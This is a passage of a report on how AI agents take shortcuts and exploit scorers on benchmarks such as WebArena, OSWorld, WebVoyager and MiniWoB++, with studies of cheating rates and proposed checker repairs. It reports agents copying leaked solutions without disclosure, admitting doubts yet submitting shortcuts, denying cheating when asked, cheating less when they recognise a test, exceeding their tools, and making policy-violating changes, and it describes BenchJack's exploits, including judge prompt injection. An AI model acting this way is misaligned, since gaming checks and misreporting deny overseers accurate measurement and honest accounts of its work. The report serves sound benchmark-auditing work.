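| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

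A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and a specific warning nearly eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the strictest instruction, which banned reading the files, might not cover running them.

The automatic log reliably records whether an agent opened the files, but opening them isn't always cheating. The note in the folder explained what the files were for, and the wording that Roth and colleagues print doesn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The log flags that run the same way it flags one in which Gemini copied the solution without saying so. Flagging both is correct for measuring ability, since neither pass shows that the agent could do the task without the files, but it would be unfair as a measure of honesty.

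An agent can also cheat in a way the log doesn't record. It then counts as honest, so Roth and colleagues call the cheating rates they report a lower bound.

BAITBENCH also uses planted shortcuts, but in machine-learning tasks, which aren't browser tasks either. An agent gets a table of data and tries to predict one column. In one of the three task types, rows from the same source, such as the same user, appear in both the training data and the public test. The agent can do well on the public test by looking up each user's earlier values, but this doesn't help on a hidden test that contains only new users. A large gap between the public and hidden scores therefore suggests that the agent used the shortcut.

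The gap alone doesn't show that a run was reward hacking, because most honest runs also did slightly worse on the hidden test. Prasad and colleagues used two model judges, which were given both scores and classified 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users and 16.3% on a task where the data contained no pattern to find.

In half of the runs, the instructions included a warning against such shortcuts. The warning cut the shortcut rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 percentage points. Four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

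This was arguably not cheating when agents got no warning. They had been told that the goal was to get the lowest error, but not that the hidden test would contain new users, and looking up a known user's earlier values is an ordinary technique in that case. The 54.0% is harder to excuse, because agents given the warning were explicitly told about this kind of overlap and told not to keep results that depended on it.

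The warning affected agents' written reasoning more than their actions. Prasad and colleagues compared matching runs, with and without the warning, in which an agent took the shortcut. The share of agents that openly questioned the method's validity but submitted it anyway rose from 9.7% without the warning to 26.5% with it. Counting confessions in agents' reasoning is therefore a poor way to compare shortcut rates between prompts.

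An auditor could plant shortcuts on MiniWoB++ pages, but would have to detect their use differently. A command-line agent has to open a file, which the system can log. A browser agent often receives the whole DOM automatically, so there is no separate access to record. The auditor can make the hidden information wrong instead. On count-shape, for example, the page could include two extra circles drawn in the background color. An agent that looks at the picture won't count them, but an agent that counts tags probably will, and its answer will be too high by two. This would distinguish looking from counting tags, even though both produce the same events on count-shape. These runs should stay out of the agent's score because the extra circles change the task.

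### How often agents take shortcuts unprompted

Cheating rates vary widely between benchmarks, even for the same models. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other programming benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench.

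*Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses shortcuts that arise more naturally in tasks with several tools, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Test | Type of task | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, run by Roth and colleagues | Programming tasks that can't be passed honestly | 78–100% |
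| Prasad and colleagues, no warning | Machine learning with planted shortcuts | 20.5–78.9% |
| Roth and colleagues, no warning | Command-line tasks with leaked solutions | 22.7–47.7% |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary agent tasks | 0.8–62.8% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Tasks with several tools | 0–13.9% |
| EvilGenie, run by Roth and colleagues | Programming | 2% or less |

A low shortcut rate can also mean that an agent barely tried. In BAITBENCH, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, about 21%, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among the runs with experiments, the rate was 47%. On MiniWoB++, the auditor should therefore report shortcuts as a share of passes as well as of all episodes.

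Gray Swan's results suggest that some of the newest models cheat much less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, but its newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than shortcuts. For example, it includes an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a large file that another team was using.

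The UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on five frontier models. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Part of the improvement may come from models recognizing tests. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, compared with 57% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Fable 5.2's rate to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only to 53%. These were quick experiments, and peralice calls the findings tentative. But if the effect is real, a low rate on an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary work.

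None of these studies measures how often browser agents skip the intended steps on pages like those in MiniWoB++. The closest case comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult questions that agents answer by searching the web. Prasad and colleagues cite a March 2026 Anthropic post about Claude Opus 4.6's performance on it as an example of models locating encrypted answers, which this report classifies as a scorer exploit rather than a shortcut.

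The rates from programming tasks are a poor substitute, partly because many agents recognize that opening a folder of solutions is questionable. A sensible agent might see nothing wrong with typing a date into a field or reading a word from the element list, because the instruction doesn't rule it out. An agent that almost never cheats on Gray Swan's scenarios could still take the shortcut on choose-date every time.

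## What audits of larger web and desktop benchmarks found

Using realistic websites doesn't prevent shortcuts. Like MiniWoB++, the larger benchmarks judge an agent mainly by its result, and audits have found answers that agents can read, interfaces they can bypass and checks that are too loose. Live websites, model judges and full desktops also allow some shortcuts that MiniWoB++ doesn't.

### How three larger benchmarks decide success

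*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on its own copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. The checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, or a program inspects the resulting page or database.

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, such as Amazon and Booking. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a settled answer, so a person or a model judges from the agent's reply and screenshots whether it succeeded.

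The project page for *OSWorld* lists 369 tasks on a Linux virtual machine with ordinary programs, including a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A separate script for each task inspects the machine after the agent finishes.

All three deliberately accept any route to the right result. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier tests that compared an agent's actions with one recorded sequence, because such tests reject other valid ways of doing the task. Their reward formula takes every action and state as input, so a WebArena checker could test the route, but the checks they describe test the outcome.

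Each benchmark also gives agents a way to bypass the pages or programs in the task. WebArena lets them open any URL, WebVoyager has an action that jumps to a search engine, and the OSWorld machine has a terminal.

### WebVoyager: half the tasks with a search engine

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested a simple search agent on 100 WebVoyager tasks, spread across the websites. The agent writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without ever using a site's menus, filters or forms. They judged the results by hand and found that it solved 51 tasks. With a sample of 100, the true share of WebVoyager tasks it can solve could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 61%.

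The agent built by He and colleagues, which could click, type and scroll through the sites, scored 59.1% on the full set. The two figures come from different samples and dates, but they suggest that many of the tasks hardly test website navigation.

The search agent took a shortcut if its score is meant to show that it can navigate a site such as Booking, but not if the score is meant to show only that it can find information on the web. He et al. checked that the answers were available on the named websites, which suggests that they expected agents to look there. But they also allowed agents to jump to a search engine, and Google Search is one of the 15 sites.

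By early 2025, some developers were reporting scores of close to 90% on WebVoyager. Searching can't explain all of that. If a share s of the tasks can be solved by searching and an agent passes a share p of all tasks, it must have passed at least

(p − s) / (1 − s)

of the others. With p = 0.90 and s = 0.51, the minimum is 80%. The formula looks like the correction for guessing, but it gives a lower limit, because it assumes that the agent passed every task that searching can solve.

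The calculation also assumes that the passes were real, which is doubtful. He et al. reported that their model judge agreed with people on 85.3% of runs. When Xue et al. applied the same method to other agents on a new set of tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge, agreement averaged 73.9%. They found that the agents' final replies often contained false claims, which the judge frequently accepted.

The new tasks come from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, which the paper introduced. The search agent solved 22 of the 100 tasks it attempted, including nearly half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Human reviewers judged that OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%. Four other agents scored between 28% and 31%, including Browser Use, whose developers had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager.

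Browser Use's drop of about 60 points does not measure shortcuts, because too much changed at once. The new tasks were harder and covered more sites, and human judges replaced the model judge. Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google Search, though only in the prompt.

Steel, a company that ranks browser agents, now lists a top WebVoyager score of 98.5%, which leaves little room for improvement. If the runs were graded correctly, that agent passed at least 97% of the tasks that can't be solved by searching.

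### OSWorld: the desktop from a terminal

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI examined OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, for a similar problem. One of the two reviewers read all 361 tasks in the usual version, which leaves out eight that need Google Drive, and the other checked a random sample. They concluded that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, and that in another 30% it can replace much of the intended use of the graphical interface with commands and Python scripts.

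Not all of these are shortcuts. In one of the terminal tasks, the agent has to close a frozen program "from the command line", so the terminal is the intended interaction. In another, it has to install an extension in a code editor, which a user could reasonably do through the terminal or the graphical interface. The clearest shortcuts are among the 30%. In one of those tasks, the agent has to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Once it finds out which file is open, a short script can do the rest. The user gets the right spreadsheet, but the score is weak evidence that the agent can operate a spreadsheet program.

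Epoch AI saw several agents take this route by using Python packages to edit spreadsheets. Claude Sonnet 4 installed such packages even though its developers' setup gave it no tool for running code. Agents with code-running tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard. Epoch AI didn't count how often agents took this route, so its 45% is the share of tasks that allow it, not the share of passes that used it.

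The formula for WebVoyager also applies here. The best agents scored almost 70% when Epoch AI wrote its analysis, so they could have passed as few as (0.70 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 45%, of the tasks that need the graphical interface. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings from August, has a top score of 90.2%. If Epoch AI's shares still hold, that agent passed at least 82% of those tasks, so using the terminal can no longer account for most of a leading score.

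The leaderboard also states whether each agent could act by running code. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without that option and without the accessibility tree. This is much better evidence of screen control than a score reported without a description of the agent's interface. It doesn't rule out the use of terminal commands, because an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal window and type them.

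Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, including checks that were too loose. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants to "zoom out a little bit". The checker accepts any lower zoom, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. This is a false pass but not a shortcut, because the agent used the zoom control as intended and got a bad result.

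OSWorld's developers had already fixed more than 300 issues, most of them in the checkers, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some checkers now accept more solutions, such as any sensible way of joining two data files. Some instructions are now narrower, for example telling the agent to use only an image editor's built-in features. A checker that inspects only the finished image often can't determine whether the agent followed that instruction.

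Epoch AI found the terminal route in a version that already included these repairs, so the repairs had not closed it. Epoch AI also found that about 10% of the instructions had changed since the repairs, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark from the same lab, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI, its checkers award points at many weighted checkpoints, and the leaderboard reports both the average share of checkpoints met and the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint. This makes one loose check less likely to decide a whole task, but checking a spreadsheet's contents still doesn't show whether the agent typed them or used a script.

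### BenchJack: passing with the task left undone

The search agent and the spreadsheet scripts at least produced what the user wanted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for ways to pass without doing the task at all, most of which are scorer exploits. They reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

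| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change the files or programs that the checker uses |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The checker runs text from the agent as code |
| Prompt injection | A model judge may treat the agent's answer as instructions |
| Weak string matching | A wrong answer can contain the expected text |
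| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The checker tests something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The checker believes results that the agent can forge |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need |

They then built BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent through a three-stage audit. During reconnaissance, the coding agent finds the scoring code, lists the tasks and works out where the checker handles anything that the agent under test controls. During the flaw scan, the coding agent checks for each of the eight classes and records the location and severity of suspected flaws. In the last stage, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official starting program, and revises it until the score stops rising.

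The last stage tests whether a suspected exploit works. The rules forbid changing the benchmark beforehand, and the exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model during an evaluation.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Only two of the benchmarks, WebArena and OSWorld, mainly test the use of websites or desktops, and most of the others involve programming. BenchJack's exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. They passed all 812 tasks on WebArena and all 369 on OSWorld. On the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of different kinds of agent tests, they passed 300 of 903.

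On WebArena, the agent's browser could open the files that held the reference answers. On OSWorld, many checks relied on data from the virtual machine, which the agent controls. One check ran data from the machine as code on the evaluator's own computer.

The leaked answers are a serious flaw in WebArena, but the perfect score of 812 out of 812 probably overstates what an agent could achieve in an ordinary run. BenchJack used a scripted stand-in for the AI model, and this script also answered the questions that the checker sends to its model judge. For tasks that depend on a page's contents, a substitute website displayed the required text. A real agent normally controls neither the judge's answers nor the website, so this part of the exploit is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own rules.

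A lower score in an audit doesn't show that a benchmark is secure, because the result depends on how hard the auditor tries. In April, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that an audit at Berkeley had reached 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack, also from Berkeley, later reached 100%.

### What patching fixed

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again on the repaired copy. The table shows the tasks that BenchJack's exploits could pass before and after the first round of repairs.

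| Benchmark | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
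| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |

The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones on most of the benchmarks. Rerunning old exploits is therefore a poor test of a repair, and auditors need to search the repaired version for new ones.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks at the top of the table. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer pass any task on WebArena or OSWorld, and it passed fewer than 10% of tasks on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro.

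According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a fix would last was whether the agent could alter the data that the checker reads. OSWorld runs its checker outside the virtual machine, so programmers could fix individual checks. On FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, the agent and the checker use the same machine one after the other, and the agent could work around every fix to the code.

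A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit within its budget. It doesn't show that none exists or that a correct solution still passes. One of the first OSWorld repairs gives a score of zero on any task whose expected result comes from the virtual machine, so even an honest agent fails those tasks. Another rejects an agent that declares a task impossible before taking at least three other actions. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, and an agent that notices this immediately would now wrongly fail. As with trivial agents, the auditor also has to run known correct solutions.

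### Loose string matching in WebArena

The 52 WebArena tasks left after the first round all had the same weakness. WebArena can compare an answer with the reference in three ways: an exact match requires identical text, a fuzzy match uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing, and `must_include` passes any answer that contains the reference text.

Zhou and colleagues introduced this rule for requests such as a customer's name and email address, where the wording around those details doesn't matter. But the rule ignores everything else in the answer, so if the correct number of orders is 3, "either 3 or 5" also passes.

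Text comparison is the only check in 335 of the 812 tasks. After the first repairs limited the length of answers, one fixed reply containing many common short answers still passed 52 tasks, or 6.4%. That would have been a large part of a good score in 2023, when the best agent in Zhou and colleagues' original experiments scored 14.41%. It matters much less now that Steel lists a best score of 74.3%.

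Real agents also receive false passes. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from AgentRewardBench, in which people labeled recorded runs. On WebArena, people agreed with only 79.0% of the passes the rule-based checker awarded, so about one pass in five was false. The figure doesn't show how many of these came from loose matching. It probably also misses most shortcuts, because a person asked whether the agent succeeded would accept a correct answer however the agent found it.

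The same checkers already reject good answers, so making every comparison stricter isn't the solution. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) corrected wrongly failed runs on a 165-task subset, which raised GPT-5.5's success rates by 5 to 8 points.

Later benchmarks differ in how they handle this problem. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more tedious web tasks, keeps the rule that the reference may appear anywhere in the answer. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on old and new designs of websites, matches whole words, so "10" no longer passes because it appears inside "100". An agent can still pass by listing several numbers, unless the task uses one of the benchmark's stricter comparisons. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena Verified as having audited reference answers and new checkers.

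Evaluators also replace benchmark checkers with their own. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a web agent, judged WebArena answers by a vote among five copies of GPT-4.1. Two WebArena scores may therefore come from different checkers, even when both agents attempted the same tasks.

### An open flaw is not a used flaw

BenchJack found exploits, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown frontier models using them in normal evaluations, and that some might be hard for a model to build. BenchJack can read a benchmark's entire source code and revise its exploit many times, whereas an agent under test usually sees only the task and gets one attempt.

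Agents could access WebArena's answers, but that doesn't show whether the agent that scored 74.3% copied them. An agent that copied the answer on every task should score close to 100%, so constant copying is unlikely, but the agent could still have copied some of them.

Evidence that an agent used a shortcut has to come from what the agent did. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the accepted fixes in the project's version history. Those answers account for about 20 points of its score, though copying may have added less than that because the model might have solved some of those tasks on its own.

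An auditor can check the addresses recorded in WebArena runs for visits to the answer files. OSWorld needs a similar check, because its expected results are available online and its machines have internet access. Epoch AI knew of no case in which an agent had downloaded those results.

Similarly, the search agent's 51% on WebVoyager shows that about half the tasks can be passed by searching, but not how often Operator or Browser Use searched instead of using the website. Of these audits, only Epoch AI's found agents taking such shortcuts in ordinary runs, and it didn't measure how much the shortcuts raised their scores.

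### What is the same on MiniWoB++, and what is new

Most of these problems have a counterpart on MiniWoB++.

| Way to pass | MiniWoB++ | Larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer | The last word of scroll-text may be in the element list | WebArena's reference answers were in files that the browser could open |
| Avoid the interface | The agent may be able to type a date instead of using the calendar | A search engine replaces site navigation, or a script replaces a spreadsheet program |
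| Satisfy a loose check | A partly correct form passes if any positive reward counts | A wrong answer contains the right text, or any lower zoom level passes |
| Do almost nothing | Some episodes of click-checkboxes may need only Submit | Declaring every task impossible passes OSWorld's impossible ones |
| Look the answer up elsewhere | Random content prevents this | Search engines and published answer files |
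| Mislead a judge | The standard checkers are scripts | A model judge believes a false report |
| Attack the evaluator's computer | The reward is in the page itself | An OSWorld check ran text from the agent's machine as code |

The first row combines a shortcut with a scorer exploit. WebArena's files are an answer key, unlike the word in scroll-text, which is part of the page's content.

The last three rows are new and follow from features that make the larger benchmarks realistic. WebVoyager's questions are about the real world, so an agent can find the answers on other websites. MiniWoB++ generates its content for each episode, so no search engine has indexed it. Open-ended questions need a judge that understands language, and that judge can be misled. A desktop agent needs broad control of a machine, which gives it more ways to interfere with the checker.

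MiniWoB++ is weaker than OSWorld in one respect, because its checker runs inside the page, where an agent that can run code can access it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that editing the pages one by one would not stop such an agent for long.

The finding that most flaws affect either one task or all of them also helps in planning an audit. A date field that accepts typing affects one page of 125 and adds at most 0.8 points to the average score. Permission to run code in the page could affect all 125, so an auditor with limited time should check the interface before the individual pages.

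## Repairing the task and its check

An auditor who has found a shortcut can block the action that makes it possible, change the page so that it no longer works, or tighten the checker to reject it. Tightening the checker is the riskiest because it can also fail runs that complete the task as intended. Restricting the agent's permissions is a better first step. In BenchJack's patching rounds, edits to individual checks rarely lasted when the agent could alter the data that the checker reads.

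### Six repairs, roughly in order of cost

| Repair | What it closes | What it may break |
|---|---|---|
| Remove actions that bypass the page | Code in the page, direct URLs, clicks on hidden elements | Tasks that need the action, such as uploading a file |
| Keep the answer out of the DOM | Reading scroll-text's last word, counting tags on count-shape | Text-only agents and screen readers |
| Record input events | Setting a slider by script, or by key if the page tests dragging | Honest use of another input device |
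| Check state held outside the page | Forged results | Scores, if the checker reads the state at the wrong moment |
| Check intermediate steps | Skipped searches, filters and menus | Valid alternatives |
| Randomize values and layouts | Fixed scripts and lucky guesses | Step limits, and comparisons with old scores |

Removing an action takes a line or two of configuration and applies to every page, whereas someone has to design each new layout and test its checker.

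BrowserGym's Eiffel Tower task needs only the easiest repair, which is to stop the agent from entering addresses. The agent then has to reach the article by searching and following links, and the checker can stay as it is.

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) applied this repair to a whole benchmark. They built MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked websites with 369 tasks, to measure 37 separate interaction skills. They removed the agent's standard tools for running JavaScript, searching the web, searching text within a page, automatically extracting a page's content, accessing files, saving as PDF and uploading files directly. So that agents can still attach files, the websites open a simulated file explorer inside the page, where the agent picks the file.

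The restrictions still let the agent open any URL, and the published action list still includes a text search that the researchers say they removed. Six of the ten agents in the comparison ran in their developers' own software, so the restrictions may not have applied to them.

The program that produces MiniWeb's training examples can read the DOM to find its target, but it does not click anything hidden, covered or off the screen. The same rule would suit MiniWoB++, whose click function does not check whether an element is visible. In the email-inbox task, an agent would then have to scroll down to an email at the bottom before opening it.

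Recorded events help when the result doesn't show how the agent produced it. MiniWoB++ already keeps a crude record. According to the Farama Foundation, its element list marks an element as "tampered" once someone has clicked it, focused it or typed in it. The mark shows that the agent touched a slider, but not whether it dragged the handle or pressed the arrow keys, so a test of dragging needs to record which one it did.

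A check that accepts only mouse drags would fail an honest keyboard user. People can move the handle of jQuery UI's *Slider*, which use-slider may or may not use, with either the mouse or the arrow keys. But a check that accepts both can hide an agent's weakness at dragging. The ten agents that Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested passed only 12.4% of the steps that called for dragging a slider or drawing a signature, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or canvas but went wrong during or just after the gesture. The agents that did set a slider exactly often used the arrow keys or typed the value. If a page is meant to test dragging, its instruction should therefore say "drag", to make clear that using the keyboard is against the rules.

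### A worked repair: scroll-text

Judging by the Farama Foundation's description, scroll-text's checker compares the submitted word with the last word of the text. The table below shows where the simple fix of also requiring a turn of the mouse wheel goes wrong.

A better condition is the one suggested earlier for reviewing recordings, that the end of the text came into view before the agent gave its final answer. The browser supplies the three numbers this needs: how far the box has scrolled, the height of the visible part and the height of the whole text. The end is in view when

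distance scrolled + visible height ≥ full height,

with a pixel or two of tolerance for rounding. In the page's script, the new check could look like this:

```
let endSeen = false, answeredAfterEnd = false;

function look() {
  if (box.scrollTop + box.clientHeight >= box.scrollHeight - 2)
    endSeen = true;
}
box.addEventListener("scroll", look);
answer.addEventListener("input", () => {
  look();
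  answeredAfterEnd = endSeen;
});
submit.addEventListener("click", () => {
  const pass = answer.value === lastWord && answeredAfterEnd;
  core.endEpisode(pass ? 1.0 : -1.0, pass);
});
```

The script runs this when it builds the page at the start of every episode. Each change to the answer field updates the second flag, so an agent that types a wrong word, scrolls down and corrects itself still passes.

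| What the agent does | Old check | Wheel required | End must be in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel to the end, then types the word | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reads the word in the element list and types it | False pass | Fail | Fail |
| Turns the wheel once, then reads the word in the list | False pass | False pass | Fail |
| Presses a key that jumps to the end, then types the word | Pass | False fail | Pass |
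| Hears the text through a screen reader that doesn't move the box | Pass | False fail | False fail |
| Reads the word in the list, scrolls to the end anyway, then types it | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The screen-reader user did what the instruction asked, by an ordinary method, but the repaired check rejects the run. The auditor may accept that if the score is meant to measure scrolling, because the run contains no evidence of scrolling. But if the score is meant to measure reading a long text, the new condition is a mistake.

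An agent in the last row has shown that it can scroll, though it didn't need to. An agent that can run code could also pass by setting the scroll position from a script. The browser then sends the page an ordinary scroll event, so the mark that exposes faked clicks doesn't expose scripted scrolling, and the auditor also has to block the agent from running code.

Another repair changes the page and leaves the checker alone. The script can hold back the last lines and add them to the text box only when the reader gets close to the bottom. The word then isn't in the element list when the episode starts, so an agent has to scroll to find it. The old comparison is enough, and the checker needs no rule about scrolling that might reject a keyboard user. The page has to show clearly that more text follows, or an agent that reads the list will not know to scroll and will fail by answering with the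 last word it can see. This version takes more work to write, but it is the better repair because it makes the shortcut useless without checking how the agent scrolled.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that has only a mouse and keyboard cannot change a flag in the page's script, but one with wider permissions may be able to.

*INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model generates websites, tasks and checkers for training agents. The generated code sets a flag whenever the function behind an important step runs. A purchase task might have flags for searching, viewing a product, adding it to the cart and checking out. The checker reads these flags together with the website's ordinary data.

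Zhang and colleagues give the example of a task to subscribe to a restaurant's newsletter. The agent earns 0.35 for submitting the form with a valid email address and the weekly specials selected, 0.30 if the stored subscription matches, and 0.35 if the site's confirmation refers to the same subscription. They say this scoring prevents shortcuts because an agent that directly edits the stored data fails the flag checks.

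That is true of an agent that adds only the subscription. But the flags and the subscription are both in the browser's local storage, so an agent that can write there could forge all three records and earn the full reward. The flags therefore catch only skipped steps and careless tampering.

The printed code has another flaw. Its last check passes if the submission record and the confirmation record have the same subscription number. Before the agent does anything, neither record exists, so both numbers are undefined and count as equal. An idle agent therefore earns 0.35, which counts as a success under a rule that passes any positive reward. An agent that submits a valid form but never gets a stored subscription or a confirmation earns the same 0.35. Requiring the confirmation record to exist would fix this, and testing with an agent that does nothing would have revealed the flaw in seconds.

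The researchers had people check 100 of the generated tasks, and 95 had a clear instruction and a checker that judged completion correctly. Such a review helps find broken tasks but is not a search for ways to cheat.

MiniWeb logs each session's requests on the server, and its checkers use this log along with the changes to the site's data. An agent can't edit the log from the page. If it is allowed to run code, however, it can still send a request without using the intended controls, which is another reason to remove the code-running action.

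*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows why such a record is worth having even when a model judge reads the whole conversation. Im ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and logged every change to the database. Human reviewers confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a change that the company's policy didn't allow, such as canceling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. A model judge passed 10 or 11 of these episodes, depending on what else it was given to read, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred.

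The rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether to expect a change. MiniWoB++ auditors have the same kind of advantage, since they know what each page requires. However, the rule can't distinguish a correct change from a wrong one.

MiniWoB++ has no server, but the agent's actions pass through a Python library outside the browser. A small wrapper around that library can log each command, read the scroll position afterward, and check the extra condition. This keeps the page's reward separate from the wrapper's result, which makes it easier to see why a run failed.

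### Checking steps along the way

In MiniWeb, a task passes only if the agent completes every required step. One task is to search a map for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open a particular café. The agent Fara1.5-4B opened the right café but left the rating filter at "Any". This run would pass a check on the final page, but it fails in MiniWeb because the filter is checked separately.

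Partial credit for such steps can also help in training. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, compares several attempts at the same task and provides no training signal if they all get the same score. When Zhang and colleagues ran an agent four times on each of 4,000 generated tasks, the attempts got different scores on 174 tasks with a pass-or-fail reward and on 767 with partial credit. An evaluator who trains with partial credit should still count an attempt as a success only if it completes every step.

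Requiring an agent's responses to follow a set format keeps its output usable, but it doesn't check the agent's route or close any shortcuts. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on live websites and gave it a positive reward only if its responses had the right format and a model judged the task successful. The format is right if the response marks the end of its reasoning and contains an action that the software can parse. Opening a URL is one of the permitted actions, so an agent that jumps straight to the right page can meet the format requirement just as easily as one that uses the menus.

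Yang and colleagues' choice of training examples may even favor shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, the agent imitated 412 successful runs by a larger model. When the larger model had solved a task more than once, they kept the shortest success. This makes sense for efficiency, but if one run used the site's filters and another skipped them, the shorter run probably skipped them. A developer who wants to train an agent to use filters should remove shortcut runs before choosing the shortest.

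### More variety, and no free passes at the start

Randomizing a page reduces how often an agent can pass by guessing or replaying a script. If the Farama tutorial's page asked for 2 to 9 clicks on Hello instead of 2 to 5, an agent that always clicks three times would pass one episode in eight instead of one in four. A higher maximum would exceed EvalScope's default limit of ten steps, because nine clicks and Submit already use all ten.

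Changing a task's layout is a better test of whether an agent reads the page than changing its numbers, as the workflow policy's low score on multi-layouts suggests. But new layouts also take more work, because a button that overlaps another in one layout out of fifty can cause false failures that nobody notices. The Farama Foundation provides a function that sets a page's random seed, so an auditor can run a reference solution on hundreds of versions of the page and reload any that fail.

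Random content should never put the page in its goal state at the start. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues generated training examples, they kept an attempt only if the check failed at the beginning and passed at the end. In the notation used earlier, that is

C(s₀) = 0 and C(sₙ) = 1.

A MiniWoB++ page can apply the first half of this rule before an episode begins, drawing new content if the checker would already pass the starting state. Click-checkboxes would then always require selecting at least one box, so an agent that presses Submit immediately would always fail.

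### The cost to honest agents

The main objection to checking the route is that most tasks have more than one valid route, and a designer won't think of them all. WebArena checks outcomes for this reason.

MiniWeb's results suggest that checkers that require every step can reject many valid runs. A person labeled 120 recorded runs without seeing the verdicts of the rule-based checkers, which search the server's log for every required step. Pham-Dinh and colleagues weighted the sample to represent all 3,759 runs and found that the checkers agreed with the person on 88.9%. Applying the sample's error rates to the full set gives about 400 false fails and fewer than 20 false passes. At those rates, the checkers rejected nearly a quarter of the runs that the person would have passed.

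The estimate is rough, because more than half of the false fails were extrapolated from three runs out of a group of 30. The researchers corrected several checkers after this audit. One of the faults they found had caused false passes instead, because a check on joining a meeting passed agents that never entered the passcode.

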